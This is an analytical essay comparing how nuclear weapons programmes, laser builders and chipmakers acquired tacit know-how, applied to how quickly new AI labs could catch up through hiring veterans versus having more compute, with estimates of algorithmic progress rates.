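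Livermore is the best case for studying weapon design separately from the production of nuclear material, because it could draw on the existing American supply. The United States founded it in California in September 1952 as its second nuclear weapons laboratory, after Los Alamos. Staff with the right clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written, and Los Alamos gave some technical help, but poor relations between the two laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Few of the new staff had designed a nuclear weapon. The core group came from Berkeley and included about twenty physicists who had just finished their doctorates.

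Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A third test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

Livermore's failures are weaker evidence that documents are not enough than they appear, because the staff had deliberately chosen a design unlike anything Los Alamos had made. An experienced team might also have failed with it. A new laboratory that had copied a proven weapon might well have succeeded the first time, since the first Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian tests all seem to have worked. The failures are therefore better evidence about trying something new without experienced colleagues, who might have warned against the design or recognised sooner why it was failing, than about copying. Frontier AI research is more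 like Livermore's choice than like copying, because a lab at the frontier has no finished recipe to follow.

### Buying the plans and the equipment

According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still took several years to make the design work. If the reports are right, this is better evidence than the Soviet case, because Pakistan began with both a proven design and some of the material. But the reports come from officials and journalists describing a secret programme, and nobody outside it can say how much effort Pakistan put into getting the design to work.

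Iraq's nuclear weapons programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, with plenty of money, ample computing power and a large scientific workforce. The team searched the published literature thoroughly, and companies in several Western countries sold it specialised machines. When international inspectors examined the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, it had neither a bomb nor a final design. MacKenzie and Spinardi think its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

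Iraq had other difficulties, though. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced it onto a slower route to fissile material, and foreign authorities intercepted some of its purchases. Even so, its team produced at least five designs, and an American weapons designer judged each one better than the last. The case shows that buying equipment did not remove the need to learn, but it doesn't show how much longer the learning would have taken.

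Dennis notes that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's skill. They expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off, but it went back to an enrichment method from the Manhattan Project. He also doubts that Libya could have used the complete weapons factory that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently promised it, because nobody there had the skills to run it. Libya would have needed its supplier to provide staff as well as machines. The factory never arrived, so this prediction was never tested.

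### Why missing skill rarely stopped a programme

Every country in the table succeeded, and every first test outside the United States up to 1995, when the study appeared, seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view. If builders needed a skill that they could learn only from earlier builders, some of these countries should have failed. Their success is consistent with the study if countries without that skill needed more time before their first test. Governments had spent enormous sums on fissile material and did not want to waste it, so they prepared for years.

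The first of the study's three concessions is that newcomers learn from another country's success. The Americans had to find out whether a bomb was possible. Later programmes already knew that it was, and knew which broad approaches had worked, so they did not have to spend money on several at once.

Skill can also come from other fields, such as civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons. Dennis notes that many American physicists arrived at the Manhattan Project with practical electronics skills learned from building and repairing amateur radios as a hobby, not from their degrees. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work and relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad in their programme's early years. In South Africa, for instance, five laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American laboratory, mostly as part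 of an education in peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Governments that worried about unemployed Soviet weapons scientists moving abroad gave less attention to students who came to learn and then went home.

Finally, all the well-documented programmes may have been more elaborate than necessary. Their builders wanted reliable arsenals that they could improve, and a group content with a crude weapon might manage with less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule this out, and they found experts who disagreed about it.

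The Nth Country Experiment was the one deliberate attempt to measure what outsiders can do. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has collected papers on it. In 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but the team finished its design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work.

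The physicists could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing. Managers feared that a surprised look from a committee member might reveal that the physicists were on the right track. The rule was a sensible precaution, because tacit knowledge passes through face-to-face contact.

The Nth Country Experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion of a popular account, Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), that scientific know-how was not the limiting factor in building a bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that censors removed most of the technical assessment from the official report. In the surviving fragments, Livermore's reviewers remark that their own calculations disagreed with the team's and that the team's confidence in its prediction seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein, a historian of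 nuclear secrecy, suspected that the weapon would have performed poorly, though he called this a hunch.

Papers later published by the National Security Archive are more favourable to the team. A State Department notice called the design workable, and James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who introduced the team's briefings, described the experiment as a success. Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the bomb would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one dropped on Hiroshima. These accounts weaken Wellerstein's doubts about the design, but the technical evidence is still secret and nobody built the device.

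The team's members were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done the same. They had the laboratory's computers and, according to Nautilus, could describe an experiment in writing and receive results that anonymous weapon designers had calculated. The experiment thus tested whether able newcomers could produce a plan from published knowledge and expert feedback. Turning the plan into a weapon would have required the engineers and skilled workers on whom the real programmes spent years.

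Later experience supports Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower". By the time the United States wanted to resume making a weapons material called Fogbank, many of the people who knew how to make it had retired, and the government had few records of the process. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, restarting production was difficult, but the new material is as good as the original or better. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses the idea of uninvention to ask how a country could make disarmament last. He thinks losing skilled people would make rearmament harder, but that a state willing to accept any delay and cost could probably still rearm.

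### How far the comparison with AI holds

Two nuclear weapons made from the same drawings can differ, whereas software can be copied exactly. Someone who obtains a trained model's parameters can run it without meeting its builders, and a lab that obtains training code doesn't need a machinist to interpret it. Most of the trouble that the Soviet and British teams had with manufacturing therefore has no equivalent in AI. Some of it does, because code written for one lab's machines may behave differently on another's, and Microsoft AI's reinforcement learning collapsed because of tiny numerical differences between two programs.

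An exact copy of a model is also not enough to make a better one. The British veterans could describe the finished bomb without knowing how to make its parts. Similarly, a company can download an open-weight model and learn little about the data or the failed experiments behind it. This matters more if the company wants to surpass the model than if it only wants to use it.

Experiments are much cheaper in AI than in nuclear weapons development. Nuclear tests were also politically sensitive, and each one destroyed the instruments closest to it. An AI team can train thousands of small models and measure the loss after every training step. Dennis argues that a programme without tacit knowledge has to make up for it through trial and error, so the delay should be shorter where trials are quick. This is probably the best reason to expect veterans to save an AI team less time than they would have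 saved a weapons programme.

That reason is weaker at full scale. Results from small models misled Microsoft AI about which data mixture would perform best, and Marin's loss spikes began only around step 70,000. A lab can't afford to repeat its largest run many times, so few people have led one, just as few Americans had designed a nuclear weapon and seen it tested. When testing stopped, younger designers became too confident in their computer programs. A team that has trained only small models could become too confident in its forecasts in the same way.

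Success can also be harder to recognise in AI. When Livermore's test left its tower standing, nobody disputed that it had failed. A training run can reach a good loss, which is easy to measure, and still produce a disappointing model. The leading labs use hundreds of evaluations to check for this, and someone has to know which results to trust.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's concessions apply more strongly to AI. A foreign government learnt from a nuclear test that a bomb was possible, and perhaps a little about how it worked. Anyone can put questions to a released AI model, and a competitor may be able to train its own model on the answers. People can also learn related skills in more places, since universities, open labs and ordinary software companies all train people who could work on frontier models. Even without stolen documents, a newcomer to AI starts with more than Khariton had.

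The supply of material complicates the comparison. Most weapons programmes spent years producing plutonium or uranium, and their designers could learn during that time. A missing skill doesn't delay a programme if the team acquires it before the material is ready. Livermore had its material from the start and needed two and a half years to get a weapon to work. A new AI lab with plenty of chips is more like Livermore, so inexperience delays it directly. If a lab instead has to wait a year or more for chips, its researchers can use the time to read papers and train small models, and hiring veterans may not bring the finished model forward by much.

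Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for the hydrogen bomb. Alternatively, teams that had built an atomic bomb may already have had most of the skill they needed. If AI works the same way, a newcomer without experienced researchers would lose most of its time on its first large model and less on each one after that.

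Finally, the Soviet Union's 1949 copy of a 1945 bomb was still enough to end the American monopoly. A company that took four years to match today's best AI model would by then be far behind its competitors. But a government worried about one particular dangerous capability would still have to worry about a team that took four years to reach it, because the capability stays the same as the best models improve.

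## Does know-how sit in individuals or in teams?

A nuclear weapons programme employed thousands of people, so it is hard to tell how much of the know-how any one of them had. The laser that Harry Collins studied is an easier case, because it fitted on a laboratory bench and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

### Learning to build a laser

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Until 1968 nobody had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere, because in denser gas the electric current tends to form an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with very short pulses, kept its success secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most laser laboratories already owned much of it.

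*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) covers seven British laboratories that by the summer of 1971 had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learnt from another that already had one working. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

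In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, connected by a lead to the upper electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, but the lead would then be too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, without needing to know why it was there.

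The instruction "keep this lead short" is easy to write down, so this knowledge was tacit only until somebody noticed that the lead's length mattered. Experienced builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

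The British universities saw one another as rivals, which weakens the study as evidence for tacit knowledge. Researchers answered visitors' questions but volunteered little, and one admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some deliberately left details out of their published papers. Collins also chose a new experimental field partly because it would illustrate his argument well. Fuller written reports might have helped, and Collins later made a similar suggestion in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). After studying attempts to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, he proposed that small additions to experimental reports would help others reproduce results.

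The skill usually passed between laboratories without anyone changing jobs. Of the twelve transfers Collins traced, only four involved someone going to work at the other laboratory for a long period. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the rest, usually between people who already had some connection. One laboratory got its introduction because a member had been best man at a wedding. Frontier AI labs don't show competitors around, so hiring a competitor's employee may be the closest substitute for a visit.

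### When no one person knows the whole job

A physicist could understand every part of a TEA laser, but Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos argues that no single profession has all the knowledge a complex project needs. He says such projects depend on several communities of specialists, and on "transactional" knowledge of how those communities work together.

If Sims is right, counting only designers underestimates how many people a weapons programme needs. The fifty or so good American designers of the late 1980s could not have machined the parts. For this reason, Los Alamos National Laboratory now records interviews with staff at all levels of its weapons programme. The employee who runs the project gives the example of a machinist with forty years' experience who can judge a part by its smell and the look of the sparks. Britain's Los Alamos veterans often lacked this kind of workshop knowledge.

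Training a frontier model also takes several kinds of specialist, who depend on one another. For example, the benefit of Microsoft AI's learning rate appeared only after reinforcement learning. A pretraining specialist who moved alone could take that learning rate to a new employer. The practice of checking such settings against later stages of training is harder to transfer, because it requires a second group that can run the test and a pretraining group willing to wait for the result.

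Not all of what we have been calling team knowledge, or transactional knowledge, depends on particular colleagues. Someone who has led a large training run knows that the pretraining group should consult the reinforcement learning group, and can set up the same arrangement elsewhere. But knowing whose warnings are nearly always right and who raises false alarms is useful only if those colleagues move too. Sims's argument applies to both kinds of knowledge, but only knowledge about particular colleagues gives a new lab a reason to hire a whole group.

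Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge goes further than Sims does. According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins's 2010 book describes individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. Even if this is right about judgment in research, a researcher would not need to stay with the same employer. A group of equally good experts at another lab might do as well.

### What Samsung gained by hiring engineers

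Korea's semiconductor industry shows how many experienced people one company chose to hire when it started far behind. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) combined interviews in Korea and Taiwan with a small statistical study of patents.

When Samsung decided in 1983 to make advanced memory chips, its chairman recruited an engineer who had worked for GE, IBM and Sharp. He helped the company hire four more experienced Korean engineers from the United States, and they planned how to acquire the technology. Samsung then opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which employed 260 local engineers at its peak. Hyundai's equivalent had 430. Some recruits earned three or four times as much as their company's chief executive.

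With help from its Silicon Valley laboratory, Samsung mastered the design and production process for a 64K memory chip in six months, though American and Japanese competitors had predicted that it would need more than three years to produce one. Ten months later the laboratory had its own design for the next generation of chip, and that design was rated better than the one Samsung had licensed.

Samsung also had documents and money, so we can't credit the engineers with all of this speed. It had bought chip designs from Micron, an American company that needed cash. Equipment makers gave Samsung full technical support because it was the first to adopt their newest machines. By 1987 it was spending 12.6% of its sales on research and development. But Micron had been reluctant to share important know-how, and Samsung might have struggled to use the designs without its recruits. Neither the Soviet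 Union nor Britain had this combination of documents and veterans when they copied the American bomb.

A few years after Samsung entered the business, most of its development team leaders had never worked for a foreign company. An internal document from 1989 lists 36 of these leaders. Fourteen had worked abroad, another fourteen had American graduate degrees but had not worked in the United States, and eight had neither studied nor worked abroad.

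Junior engineers mattered as well as the most senior people. When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the President of Korea to intervene, and both returned to Samsung. But some junior engineers who had developed Samsung's most advanced technology still moved to Hyundai and LG, and they led its spread within Korea.

Song and colleagues searched patent records from 1975 to 1995 and found 28 engineers who had patented first for an American organisation and then for a Korean or Taiwanese one. The patents these engineers filed after moving cited 572 earlier patents, 8.4% of which belonged to the engineer's old employer. That is about 2.4 times the 3.5% found in a comparison set with the same technology and dates. The engineers cited other patents from their old region only slightly more than expected, and that difference could be due to chance. The knowledge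 they carried therefore seems to have come more from a particular company than from Silicon Valley in general. The sample was only 28 people, all of whom filed patents in both jobs, so the study can't show how typical this was.

A companion paper, Song, Almeida and Wu's *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), studied when engineers who left American firms for foreign ones were most likely to transfer knowledge. Transfer was more likely when the new employer was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A new AI lab has little past research to be tied to, so by this finding it should learn more from a veteran than an established lab would, although the study did not measure the quality of the resulting products.

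### How much of a recruit's knowledge spreads to colleagues

A company that hires an expert hopes that other employees will learn from her. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tested how far this happens. They took 3,976 American patents whose inventors later changed firms, and matched each with a similar patent whose inventor had stayed put. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move. If *R* is the citation rate for the recruits' patents and *C* the rate for the matched ones, the estimated effect of hiring is

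(*R*_after − *R*_before) − (*C*_after − *C*_before)

Firms cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before hiring them. Subtracting the earlier rates keeps this existing interest from being counted as an effect of the hire.

Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of her earlier inventions by 202%, from a low base of about 14 citations a year per thousand such patents. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own work, and only a third came from inventors who had neither made the original invention nor collaborated with her. Her share remained steady over the years, although they had expected it to shrink as her colleagues learnt from her.

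This suggests that much of the know-how stays with the individual even after she joins a new team, and that the firm might lose it if she left again. Another explanation is that people like to continue their own line of research, and her colleagues may have understood her inventions but not needed them. Citations also measure the use of ideas rather than skill, and some come from patent examiners. The most important limitation for our question is that the sample includes only patents with a single inventor, which makes the comparison cleaner but favours ideas that one person could develop alone. Inventions that needed a team might be much harder for one person to take to a new firm.

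Knowledge can also flow back to the employer that lost the person. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms were more likely to cite a competitor's patents after losing employees to it. Former colleagues probably keep talking, much as the laser builders did.

### AI workers and the companies they come from

Two recent studies of AI workers use employment records instead of patents. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) followed job moves among more than 16,000 American firms between 2010 and 2023. They estimated that firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI. After adjusting for the number of workers, the gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain for other information technology.

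The gain was large when recruits came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, and small or absent otherwise. Wang and colleagues found evidence that such companies produce generalists who have seen more of the process. This helps to reconcile Collins with Sims. Someone from a lab that divides its work finely may bring one specialty, while someone from a lab where researchers follow a model through every stage may also bring some of the team's knowledge. But most firms in the study were using AI in their business rather than training frontier models, so we can infer little about a frontier lab from the size of the gain.

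Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, asked whether a company's place in the hiring network matters as well as the size of its AI workforce. They began with about 535 million employment records and mapped moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They scored each company with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages:

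PR_*i* = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ_*j* PR_*j* × (*w*_*ji* / *s*_*j*)

Here *N* is the number of companies, *w*_*ji* is the number of AI workers who moved from company *j* to company *i*, *s*_*j* is the number who left *j* for any company in the network, and *d* is 0.85. A company scores highly if it attracts a large share of the people leaving other high-scoring companies.

A one-standard-deviation rise in this score (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year. Enterprise value is roughly the cost of buying a company and taking on its debts. The estimate covers 3,329 firms and controls for their assets, cash, and numbers of AI and other staff. Li and colleagues also compared about 140 companies that had risen sharply in the network with similar companies that had not. Those that had risen were worth about 10% more on average over the following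 years, although the evidence that they earned higher profits was weak.

One explanation is that people from well-connected companies bring useful knowledge. Another is that a company with good prospects attracts both talented staff and investors, so the recruits may not have caused the investment. Li and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Even if the effect on market value were causal, it would not measure model capability. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US companies in 2022, and none of them is known for frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not listed companies, and the three markets exclude China. The data also end in 2022, before most of the competition for people who can train large language models. Neither this study nor the one by Wang and colleagues separates people who moved alone from people who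 moved with their team.

### Turning skill into equipment

Laboratories can sometimes buy what they once had to learn from people. Copying DNA by PCR used to require "golden hands", until a machine replaced them. Dennis points out that users still need training on the machine. But that skill is smaller and more common, and the manufacturer now handles the difficult part.

The TEA laser also began to change from a skill into a product within a few years. Two Canadian firms bought the rights to make it, and one British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one. The inventors gave these manufacturers engineering drawings and continuing advice, so even this change relied on personal contact at first.

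In AI, a training program would count as the same kind of standardisation if people who had never met its developers could use it to train a large model on their own machines. Besides being published, the code would need settings that work without expert adjustment and checks that catch common faults before they waste a run. As a small example, a program that switched on QK-Norm by default would save a later team from repeating Marin's long search. Automatic monitors for instability would replace a little more of the experienced engineer's skill at recognising a bad loss curve.

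When a lab builds its engineers' skill into software, a veteran's routine skill becomes less valuable, but the software helps other labs catch up only if it is public. If it is private, engineers who leave take with them less of what they need to do the same work elsewhere, because they may have used the software without learning how it works. A new lab can use public software to do that work without hiring them.

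Tools also tend to fail when used in new ways, as Hugging Face's data-loading program did during a long training run. Frontier labs keep changing the design, the data and the scale, whereas a PCR machine repeats a settled procedure. Standard software should therefore help most with established methods, and people who can work out why it failed will remain useful at the frontier.

### How many people would have to move, and whether together

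A lab may need only a few experienced people to repeat well-documented work, and they need not have worked together before. Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 suggests this, as does the success of the laser builders who relied on visits and calls. If one person knows most of the steps and the rest are published, a new team can work out what is missing by trial and error.

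For frontier work the number is probably larger, because few people have recent experience of every stage. A reasonable minimum is one veteran for each main specialty (data, pretraining, computing infrastructure, reinforcement learning and evaluation), including at least one who has led a whole project. That is about five people if each is very good, and perhaps twenty or thirty if the lab wants some depth in each field. This is a guess based on how the work divides, and no study has measured it. Samsung began with five experienced engineers and soon hired hundreds, but it was also learning to manufacture chips, which an AI lab can leave to its suppliers.

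The number of experienced specialists a lab hires probably matters more than whether they have worked together. Colleagues who already trust one another can start faster and spend less time arguing about methods. But strangers who have each done the job elsewhere can learn to work together, and they may know about a wider range of failures. A new lab could therefore hire one specialist from each of five competitors and have much the same know-how as a team that had left a single lab. A rule that stopped only group departures would not prevent this.

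## How much of the difference between AI developers does compute explain?

A lab that has hired a veteran for each specialty still needs chips, and an established competitor may have ten times as many. To weigh know-how against chips, we need to express both in the same unit. Researchers do this with effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. A team that doubles its efficiency can reach the same performance with half the operations. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also raises *A*, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

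### How long a private advantage lasts

Suppose a lab's private know-how makes its training *m* times as efficient as the best public methods, and public methods improve *g*-fold each year. After *t* years they will be *g*^*t* times as efficient as they are now. An outsider with the same compute can match the lab's present performance once *g*^*t* = *m*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lead in years:

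*t* = ln *m* / ln *g*

For a fourfold advantage (*m* = 4), the lead depends heavily on how fast everyone else improves:

| Yearly improvement in public methods (*g*) | Lead from a fourfold advantage |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 15 months |
| 6-fold | About 9 months |
| 16-fold | 6 months |
| 60-fold | About 4 months |

This is the time an outsider needs to reach the lab's present level. If the lab keeps making discoveries and stays four times as efficient as the public methods, the outsider will remain the same number of months behind. Because the time grows with the logarithm of the advantage, a sixteenfold advantage lasts only twice as long as a fourfold one.

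We can add a difference in chips to the formula. If the lab also has *n* times as much compute and the outsider never buys more chips, the outsider's delay is (ln *m* + ln *n*) / ln *g*. With *m* = 4, *n* = 10 and *g* = 3, the delay is about 40 months, of which know-how accounts for 15 and chips for 25. By the same formula, the 1.69-fold gain that Microsoft AI got from three redesigns would be worth almost six months at *g* = 3 and a little over two at *g* = 16.

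### How fast public methods improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation relates the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the date. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining.

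The 2024 paper's equation treats all labs as equally efficient at any one time. Epoch AI's review, written by someone who worked on that paper, now calls this assumption clearly false. It also reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is especially awkward here because we want to measure differences in efficiency between labs.

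The sixfold rate is the main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI gives a confidence interval of 2-fold to 50-fold across different families of models.

The two highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

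Rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced most of the result. He withdrew this objection after MIRI's author excluded both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. Shah also agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. MIRI's author had forecast in the original post that the following year would bring about a 20-fold improvement. Shah's own forecast, given in reply, was about 13-fold, so the two disagreed less than their argument had suggested.

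Catching up may be quicker than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can use distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). MIRI's rates are therefore more relevant to an outsider trying to reach a fixed level of capability.

They may still be too high for an outsider without veterans. MIRI's post checks them by comparing two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The later model came seven and a half months after the earlier one and beat it with about a tenth of the compute. But Qwen made both models, so its engineers already had the know-how behind the first. The fastest followers in the data also include companies full of experienced people. *g* is supposed to describe what anyone can do with public methods, and these measurements can't separate that from what veterans do at a new employer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper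 on how weaker developers might catch up, adds that frontier companies may keep some of their improvements from spreading, which would slow followers.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) report a small experiment with a result at the other extreme. They combined public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and found that efficiency grew only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold advantage would last about three years. But their models were tiny, the tests were easy, and they expected some methods to help only in larger models.

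Even the estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known figures of around 3-fold or 4-fold a year measure different things, since some describe the cost of training a model and another the cost of running one. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that overall progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. At that rate, a fourfold advantage would last about seven months, with an 80% range of four months to two years, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

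### A search for the "secret sauce"

Researchers have studied *m* less than *g*. The best attempt to measure it is the analysis of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, who belong to a research group at MIT. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The group took each model's score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

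ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *C* + δ + ν + ε

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. δ captures the period in which the model was released, and therefore the progress that all developers share. ν is the developer's "secret sauce", and ε is what is specific to one model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute roughly doubles the odds. A developer's effect converts into an efficiency multiplier of 10^(ν/β), which corresponds to *m*.

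Across all 809 models, differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, and differences between developers explained 14–18%. Nearly half remained unexplained. Among models from major developers alone, compute explained 45%.

Compute looks far more important in the models with the highest scores. It accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the sample, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in between. On the logarithmic scale, that growth alone would have raised performance by 2.9 points, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards, which offset part of these gains.

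Know-how matters more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold during the period. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this drop.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. This seems right over several years. But compute does not necessarily explain 88% of one frontier lab's lead over another at a given moment. That figure reflects 5,000-fold growth in compute over about two years, and the gaps in compute between frontier labs at any one time are much smaller. If one lab has twice the compute of another and is four times as efficient, its efficiency accounts for two-thirds of its lead in effective compute.

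The study's coefficients suggest differences of about this size. In the larger half of the major developers' models, OpenAI comes out about four times as efficient as Google or DeepSeek. But the comparison rests on only 61 models, and OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so the group had to use outside estimates. A fourfold error in those estimates would be enough to create the gap or hide it. In the full sample, the data don't even establish that OpenAI is more efficient than small developers.

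The spread within companies is much larger. After allowing for the developer and the release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. A company's staff can draw on broadly the same secrets for every model. Some of the spread must come from errors in the data and from models built for different purposes, such as coding. But if even part of it is real, having the right know-how at a company doesn't ensure that a team will use it well in a particular model.

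### How much of the efficiency is in anyone's head

A company's efficiency can come from its files as well as its people. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from that of training recipes by training models on every combination of old and new recipes with old and new text. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a team could benefit from better text without changing its recipe.

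If the same is true inside the frontier labs, much of what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce" would stay at the lab when a researcher resigns. Patel and Han caution that better data may matter less for large models, which can learn from huge amounts of mediocre text.

One of the highest multipliers in the MIT study may come partly from data. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Epoch AI, in its review, cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good illustration of how synthetic data (text written by another model) can improve efficiency. The usual accounts of training compute leave out the larger model that wrote the text, so some of the 60-fold advantage may come from another developer's compute.

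### What the regression leaves out about people

The study may also understate what people contribute. Researchers with good reputations attract money for chips, and when their model turns out well, the equation attributes the result to the chips. Including a term for each developer only partly solves this problem, because the term is fixed for the whole period. If a company hires better people and triples its compute in the same year, the regression can't separate the two effects.

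Skill can also determine whether a lab can use a large amount of compute at all. Patel and Han argue that better recipes helped mainly by making this possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and much research has gone into solving these problems. To calculate what 5,000 times more compute would have done by itself, Mertens and colleagues assume that the 2023 team could have completed such a large training run successfully. Marin's loss spikes suggest that this assumption is generous. A lab whose run fails may also release nothing, and then its lack of skill doesn't show up in the data.

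The study also counts only the operations used to train the released model. A veteran who saves her team fifty failed experiments makes development much cheaper, but the finished model looks no more efficient by this measure.

Finally, the sample excludes models that reason at length before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. When the group added the ten reasoning models it had left out, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, although compute was still the largest factor. Soon after the sample ends, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 and took less compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

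Total compute also doesn't closely track results. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, yet it was one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Better know-how could explain this, but so could OpenAI's much larger number of users, whose queries take up chips it could otherwise use for research.

### Methods that need scale to pay off

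*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that *C* and *A* are not independent, although we have so far multiplied them as though they were. To find which inventions had produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, the researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. A lab that collects five secrets from five competitors should therefore expect less than the product of their separate benefits.

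Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at different sizes, the transformer, on which almost all current language models are based, and the LSTM, an older kind of network that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The group extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing a budget between model size and training text.

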